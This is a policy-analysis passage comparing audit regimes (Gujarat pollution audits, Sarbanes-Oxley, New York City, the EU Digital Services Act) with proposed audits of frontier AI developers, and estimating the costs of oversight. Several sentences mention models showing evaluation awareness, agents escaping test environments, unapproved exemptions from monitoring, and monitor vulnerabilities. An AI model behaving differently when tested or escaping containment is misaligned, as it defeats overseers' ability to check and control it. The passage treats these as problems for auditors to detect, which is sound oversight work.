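The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties, which include assessing the risks its service poses to society. Under the text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must include specific recommendations and a timetable. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*.

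In the first reports, published in November 2024, auditors gave adverse or qualified opinions to 18 of the 19 platforms, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article from the audit firm KPMG. The platforms had chosen and paid these auditors, so auditors don't always give their clients a clean report. The large accounting firms have reputations to protect, and they knew the European Commission would read their work. Duflo and colleagues had suggested that reputation can make auditors more honest in a market with few firms, though they doubted it was enough by itself.

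An adverse opinion is less informative when auditors don't agree on what the law requires. Before the audits began, more than 40 organisations and individuals commented on the European Commission's draft rules, and all wanted clearer criteria, according to Holistic AI, a company that sells AI audits. The Commission required a "reasonable level of assurance" but let auditors develop their own tests.

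DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that auditors left gaps, hesitated to interpret the law, and did little to assess wider risks, especially those from the systems that recommend posts and videos. In some cases the platform had set the benchmark it had to meet.

One duty concerns how influencers disclose advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared reports on eight platforms and found that all had passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested it more rigorously than others, so users can't tell from the results which platform does this well. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a wider study of the 19 platforms' reports, also found significant problems with how auditors verified platforms' disclosures about themselves.

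X responded to its first audit by hiring a different firm, BDO, instead of working towards the audit's recommendations, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Companies change auditors for many reasons, and a new firm isn't necessarily lenient. BDO (2025) audited X under an international assurance standard that sets rules for how an auditor gathers evidence, but not for what a platform must do about a harmful recommendation system.

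The Commission has since fined X €120 million under the Act and obtained binding commitments from TikTok (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). It is unclear how much the audits contributed to either. There is no good public estimate of what these audits, or New York's, cost.

### Which features mattered

| | Gujarat after the reform | Sarbanes-Oxley | New York City | Digital Services Act |
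|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The company | The employer | The platform |
| Criteria | Numerical pollution limits | A detailed auditing standard | Set formulas, with much left to the auditor | Broad duties that auditors interpret differently |
| Consequence of a bad result | Possible closure or loss of power | Lost investor confidence, possible enforcement | Civil penalties, poorly enforced | Fines of up to 6% of turnover |
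| Evidence that conduct improved | Lower pollution, mainly at the dirtiest plants | Mixed | Little | Little so far |

Duflo and colleagues tested their reforms as a package, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. They argue that each part supports the others. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses, auditors benefit from being known as lenient. With random assignment alone, a plant could still bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work.

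The evidence for the bonuses is separate and weaker. When they began in the second year, reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new rules but not at the others. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but paying auditors for accuracy is promising wherever someone can measure it.

Most proposals for AI audits focus on fees and conflicts of interest. The evidence from Gujarat supports that concern but also suggests spending more effort on re-checking auditors' work. Gujarat's old system had rules on independence and allowed auditors' certificates to be revoked, but false reports were still common because hardly anyone checked them.

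Better audits gave the regulator more accurate information, and the plants most likely to be punished responded to that. Audits can therefore become much more accurate while most of the audited companies change very little.

### Frontier AI compared with factories and accounts

A second team can check whether an auditor told the truth by measuring the same chimney with the same equipment. In AI, a developer could keep an exact copy of the tested model and its safeguards so that a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. This would work for a claim such as "the monitor stopped 98 of 100 attempts", but not if the developer has made the model inaccessible, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

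Re-checking would also work less well for a judgement such as "the risk is very low". METR has agreed with Anthropic's verdicts but found some of the evidence for them inadequate, and a re-check can't show which of them weighed the evidence correctly. Repeating a poor test also doesn't fix its flaws, as New York's median scores show.

The factories had something like evaluation awareness, because they knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. Surprise re-checks help with this. AI evaluators can likewise hide their tests from the company, but hiding a test from the model itself is harder.

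#### Rare disasters and few developers

Pollution happens every day, so researchers could measure whether it fell. The disasters that most worry AI safety researchers may never happen, with or without audits. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and audits cut that to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 61% to 78%. That is a large benefit, but a decade without a catastrophe would be the most likely result either way, so we would learn little from it about whether the audits had worked.

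Researchers could count smaller failures instead, such as agents that escape their test environment or exemptions from monitoring that nobody approved. These happen often enough to study. But a developer that looks harder will find more, so a rising count could mean better monitoring, just as more financial restatements can mean better auditing. Independent re-checks of a random sample of logs would help to show whether failures had become more common or monitoring had improved.

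Even with a good measure, there are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment. The researchers there had readings from hundreds of plants, so they could spot a suspicious cluster just below the limit. Anthropic privately estimated that AI had made its research just under twice as fast, which put it just below its warning threshold. That single estimate does not prove manipulation, because Anthropic may have made it honestly and there is no large group of developers to compare it with. An evaluator could still randomise within a company, for example by drawing lots to decide which of its hundred safety claims to investigate thoroughly.

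#### Changing systems and unsettled standards

Financial auditors deal with constantly changing accounts partly by examining the controls that produce them. AI auditors can likewise examine a developer's procedures, which change more slowly than its models, and the Illinois law requires them to.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors from an established profession gave favourable opinions on controls at two-thirds of the companies whose accounts later proved wrong, so a clean report on an AI developer's procedures is only modest evidence that its models are safe. An adverse report may be more useful because it identifies something specific to fix, but only if someone makes the company fix it.

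Because AI lacks settled standards, AI audits look more like those under the Digital Services Act than those in Gujarat. Regulators don't need to wait for perfect criteria. The first platform audits exposed disagreements about the law that officials could settle before the next round, and people could criticize New York's formula because the city had published it. Regulators can require auditors to explain how they interpreted each duty, then issue guidance when the interpretations conflict.

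#### Assigned auditors and a regulator that acts

Gujarat's auditors sent their readings to a regulator that could have a plant's power cut off. No AI regime yet combines assigned auditors, re-checks and a regulator that routinely acts on the results. Illinois provides for neither assigned auditors nor re-checks. An evaluation under the EU's AI Act comes closer, because the Commission can appoint the experts and act on their findings, but it is meant for particular doubts about a model rather than regular checks.

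Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and more auditors wanted to join the new scheme than it had work for. Specialists in frontier AI are scarce, and some already work with the companies they would examine. Officials could still assign evaluators by expertise and reserve a few independent ones for surprise re-checks. Those re-checks might be the easiest part of the reform to copy, because they need far fewer people than a full second audit and could begin while developers still choose their own auditors.

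## What oversight costs developers and the companies that deploy their models

Frontier developers have so far paid nothing for most of their outside oversight. METR does not charge them, so they provide only access, model usage and staff time. That will change when the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Nobody has carried out one of these audits yet, so any cost figure is an estimate.

### A developer's direct costs

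Brundage and colleagues guessed that auditors would charge $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. According to Cooley, large developers will also have to pay charges that help cover the cost of administering the Illinois and New York laws.

Staff time is harder to estimate. The US Department of Commerce produced a figure for a related duty, a proposal that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to it every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Split evenly among 15, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's work. Three trade groups called the estimate much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500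 a year per company, compared with about $33,000 for 333 hours at $100 an hour.

Neither figure comes from a developer's records, and official estimates of paperwork can be far too low or far too high. The Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 such estimates in 2018 and found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours. Their estimates were mostly higher than the official ones, but they aren't evidence of what compliance costs.

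Outside tests also use computing power. OpenAI gave the three Hugging Face investigators free model usage worth about $400,000. Providing it probably cost the company less, unless its chips were so busy that other work had to wait.

Secrets can also leak from an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense. Attackers later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but it is an attractive target because it holds unpublished material from four competing developers. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the evaluator's work on the developer's own devices, as OpenAI did for the review of its monitoring.

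The cost of a leak is hard to estimate because leaks are rare but could be very damaging. In a hypothetical case where a stolen training method is worth $1 billion to competitors and the chance of losing it through an evaluator is one in a thousand each year, the expected loss is $1 million a year. With numbers like these, a developer might worry more about leaks than about the fee.

### The cost of a yearly audit

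METR's study of research speed at Anthropic is a useful starting point because it examined one question at one company in depth. The study took eleven weeks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the METR group as a small team. The estimate below assumes five people working full-time, or 55 staff-weeks, at $10,000 per staff-week. That rate is equivalent to about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads.

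The study also took up Anthropic staff time. The two researchers who helped METR most "spent substantial time" on it, according to a passage from METR's report quoted by thezvi. If each spent half of the eleven weeks on it, that is 11 staff-weeks. The interviews, about fifteen in all, might add one more, and approving access and checking a 100-page report for secrets would add another eight. The total is 20 staff-weeks, which the estimate values at $20,000 each because frontier developers pay very well.

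A yearly audit might cover five areas, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research and information security.

| Cost | One area | Five areas |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators: 55 staff-weeks per area at $10,000 | $550,000 | $2.75 million |
| Company staff: 20 staff-weeks per area at $20,000 | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Model usage, as in the Hugging Face investigation | $400,000 | $2 million |
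| Total | $1.35 million | $6.75 million |

A $6.75 million audit would be 1.35% of annual revenue for a developer just over the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and about 0.03% for one with $20 billion. A 3% penalty would cost Alphabet more than €9 billion, which implies turnover of more than €300 billion, so the audit would cost it about 0.002% of turnover. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, however, rather than from AI models.

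The total cost depends most on how much work the auditor does in each area. The test of OpenAI's monitoring took two people three weeks, or six staff-weeks. If each of the five areas took the same amount of work, and company time and model usage shrank in proportion, the audit would cost about $740,000. Doubling the evaluators' pay in the main estimate would raise the total by only 40%.

The main estimate may also be too high because an evaluator that already knows a company can answer a second question more cheaply. METR produced two publications from its eleven weeks, the long study and a review of a chapter in Anthropic's risk report.

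A developer that thought only about money would have little reason to buy the deeper audit. The maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is $1 million, so even skipping the audit might cost less than $6.75 million. The cheaper audit costs less than the fine and would probably satisfy the law, as long as the auditor could defend it under general auditing standards. Audits in Illinois are therefore likely to be nearer the bottom of this range unless customers or investors ask for more.

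#### What a delay would add

None of these figures includes the cost of releasing a model late, which depends on how long the review delays it. In a hypothetical case, a developer that waits a week for an evaluator could lose 5% of that week's sales to competitors.

| | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of five areas | $6.75 million | $6.75 million |
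| One week's delay | About $0.5 million | About $19 million |

The audit takes a larger share of the smaller company's revenue, while a delay costs both companies the same share. A one-week delay would cost the larger developer almost three times as much as the audit. This helps explain why a company might invite evaluators in but refuse to let them delay a launch.

The Illinois audit should cause little delay because it reviews the company's past conduct. The EU's Code of Practice is more likely to delay a release, since it calls for outside evaluators to assess a model before it goes on the European market. A developer can avoid most of the wait by giving evaluators the model while its own tests are still running, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 two weeks before release. The delay becomes expensive when evaluators find a serious problem, but in that case the public probably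 needs the delay.

### Findings that end up in court

An auditor's report creates a written record of what a company knew. Cooley warns that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" because they identify unresolved risks and gaps between written policy and practice. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of court. For example, a company might have its lawyers commission a practice audit before the official one. It could then fix the worst problems and argue that the findings were privileged.

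A rehearsal audit would improve safety if the company fixed the problems it found. But a company afraid of creating evidence may discourage its staff from writing down doubts, which would leave the official auditor with less to review. Cooley doesn't estimate the cost of the legal exposure, which could range from nothing for a late filing to billions if there were proof that managers ignored a warning before a disaster.

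From the public's point of view, much of this isn't a cost of oversight. If an audit reveals that a developer broke the law, the fine results from the breach, and victims who win compensation gain what the company loses. The waste is what companies spend to avoid leaving a record. Cooley also sees advantages for developers, since an audit can reveal a weakness before it leads to a lawsuit and may make a regulator less likely to investigate.

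### What deployers have to do

Deployers rarely need a frontier audit of their own, because the state frontier laws apply to companies that train models. Deployers' main costs come from rules about how they use AI.

California, for example, commissioned economists to estimate what its privacy rules would cost as first drafted. Businesses would have to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data and send the state a short version every year. Businesses that let software make significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, would also have to tell people beforehand and let them opt out. According to Rinehart, the economists estimated that the first risk assessment would take 120 hours and cost $6,768, and that the rules on automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours of programming and cost $21,874 to $32,810.

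A business covered by both would therefore spend roughly $29,000 to $40,000 in the first year and perhaps $4,000 to $12,000 each year after that. Small companies might pay more because they have to hire consultants. Rinehart calculates that the risk assessment alone would cost $17,760 at a typical consultant's rate.

These sums are small for one business, but the economists estimated that the two rules would cost all businesses together more than $1 billion in the first year. If ten frontier developers each paid for the $6.75 million audit, the total would be $67.5 million. People who warn that AI regulation will cost billions may well be right about rules like California's, but those rules mostly involve self-assessment by thousands of deployers, so their cost is a poor guide to the cost of sending auditors into a few frontier developers.

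The EU also puts duties on deployers. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses apply, an employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the underlying model changes without notice, the employer may struggle to show that its earlier checks still apply.

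#### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer that changes a general-purpose model can become its provider under EU law and take on some of the developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the deployer would have to use more than 10^25.

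Fine-tuning a model on a company's customer emails would use a tiny fraction of that amount, so the company would remain a deployer. A business that exceeded the threshold would have to document its changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the business would also have to notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models.

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a deployer may not be able to calculate a third of it. In that case, the deployer may under the guidelines use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. Very few deployers are likely to come near either figure.

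#### Contracts and sudden withdrawals

Many deployers also have customers who want assurances. A hospital buying a tool built on a frontier model might ask the seller for security certificates, a warning before the model changes, and compensation if the tool fails. The seller can safely promise these only if the developer has promised the same to the seller, but a small company has little power to negotiate with a frontier developer.

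Investors may add to the pressure. Mondaq advises them to ask whether an AI company has had a covered audit, what the auditor found and how the company responded. It suggests that they ask further questions if the company has no audit record at all. Legally voluntary audits could therefore become hard to avoid, at least for companies that need to raise money.

Losing a model altogether is a more serious problem. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 left customers without it for 18 days. Those who had built products on it had to switch to another model or stop the service. Because the model came back with a stricter filter, some products may also have needed retesting.

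A deployer can protect itself against the withdrawal of a model by keeping a second one ready, but it then has to test its product on both. Oversight could make withdrawals more or less common. A regulator with the power to recall models may use it, while an evaluator who finds a fault before release spares deployers from building on a model that is later withdrawn. Even when an evaluator finds a fault after release, a few weeks' notice of the withdrawal would help deployers a great deal.

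### Could one audit replace many checks?

In principle, a single trusted audit could save thousands of deployers from asking a developer the same questions. If each deployer would otherwise spend 20 hours checking the developer's safety and security claims, the audit would save each of them $1,128, at the average hourly rate of $56.40 that California's economists used for risk assessments. The total savings would cover the audit's $6.75 million cost once about 6,000 deployers relied on it.

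A successful developer could easily have that many business customers, but the saving of 20 hours is only a guess. Deployers also may not get the answers they need from a frontier audit. The Illinois audit covers catastrophic risk, while a hospital wants to know whether the model misreads patient notes or leaks them. No outside audit of the developer can show how the model behaves with the hospital's own records and staff, so the hospital would still have to test that itself.

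Information security is the most promising area for a shared check. Deployers that send confidential documents to a model and auditors worried about stolen weights both care whether thieves can get into the developer's systems. Companies already use SOC 2 reports to avoid answering each customer's questions about ordinary security separately, and an audit of a frontier developer could extend that practice. The developer would probably have to show customers more than the redacted public version of the audit report, under a confidentiality agreement.

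To prevent some duplicate work, California's SB 813 directs the state agency to let companies reuse earlier audits and assessments that met substantially similar requirements, possibly including SOC 2 reports, according to Mondaq. Someone still has to compare the old report with the new requirements and fill any gaps. Reusing audits should save money for companies that already have good ones, but the agency has not yet published its criteria, so there is no record of how much.

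### Who would do the work

Money is not the main obstacle at present. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and it refuses donations even from employees of frontier developers. METR says its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and that it earns a little from advising the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

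Under the assumptions above, a thorough audit of five areas takes 275 staff-weeks, or about six people for a year. Auditing five developers would take about 30 people for a year and cost $13.75 million in evaluators' time. METR's commitments could cover that for about five years if METR did nothing else.

Thirty people is a lot to draw from a dedicated workforce that Brundage and colleagues estimated at only a few hundred. These specialists are not interchangeable, since an expert in biological weapons can't audit a data centre's chips. Many already work with a developer and would have a conflict of interest. METR alone published eleven evaluations, reviews and investigations of developers between March and early November 2026, nearly all involving Anthropic or OpenAI. It also wants to study monitoring and look into more incidents. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026)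 that it was investing heavily in hiring, which will help METR but may take people from other evaluators.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks current audit teams are far too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says of METR's staff at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and says undersized audit teams present sampling error as assurance.

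Six people can't read everything, as he says, but no auditor of a large company does, and a random sample can support a sound conclusion about the rest. His criticism is stronger when evaluators look only where the company points them, or when they report on the whole company after seeing one part of it. The estimate above suggests that six people could examine about five areas a year in some depth, with little time left for anything unexpected.

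Commercial firms could add capacity, and Faculty has already begun working with Anthropic. Such firms can raise pay to attract staff and pass the cost on to developers, but they would depend on those clients for income. Donations avoid this problem, though donors can change their minds, and it is odd for charities to pay to check some of the world's richest companies. The industry levy that Brundage and colleagues mention would more fairly charge the industry itself.

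### The case that oversight mainly adds cost

#### Overlapping regimes

Developers face similar duties in several states. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California gives a developer 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York gives it 72 hours after it reasonably believes one has happened. Illinois also allows 72 hours. New York lets its regulators write further rules, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature, so their definitions could diverge over time.

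For reports and other documents, this is more of a nuisance than a serious burden. A developer can prepare one incident report for the earliest deadline and send it to all three states, although it may have to correct the report as it learns more. Cooley notes that Illinois accepts existing system cards for many of its disclosures. Lawyers still have to check each definition, but that costs little compared with training a frontier model.

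The objection would be much stronger if more states required audits. Three separate audits at $6.75 million each would cost over $20 million, or 4% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold, and the third auditor would mostly repeat the work of the first two. States could avoid this duplication by accepting one another's audits, and the FRONTIER Act would avoid it with a single federal audit.

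#### Fixed costs that favour large firms

This objection holds for developers just above a threshold. As a share of revenue, the audit in the worked estimate costs a company with $500 million in revenue about 40 times as much as one with $20 billion. Auditors probably can't scale the audit down in proportion to revenue, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

The thresholds protect most start-ups. While it was considering SB 53, California's legislature raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large, according to the California Assembly committee. But every increase also exempts companies whose models may be as capable as those of the largest developers. It would be better to vary the depth of the audit with the danger of the model, or to help smaller developers pay for it, than to exempt them.

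#### Paperwork instead of safety work

The people who can answer an evaluator's questions are often the ones a developer most needs for its own safety work. In the worked estimate, a yearly audit takes 100 staff-weeks of company time, or the work of about two people for a year. A large safety team could spare them, but a small one might have to drop a project.

But some of that time produces safety work. METR's questions led Anthropic to discover that it had misjudged how its training affected the chain of thought. METR reports that its employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring. At the rate used above, those three weeks would have cost about $30,000, which seems well worth it even if only one vulnerability mattered.

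The objection is more convincing against routine filings. Illinois asks developers for a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, and officials may not have time to read it. If nobody reads it, the hours spent writing it are wasted unless the deadline makes the company do an assessment it would otherwise have skipped. Developers who complain about paperwork could strengthen their case by recording how many hours their safety staff spend on each oversight requirement and publishing the totals.
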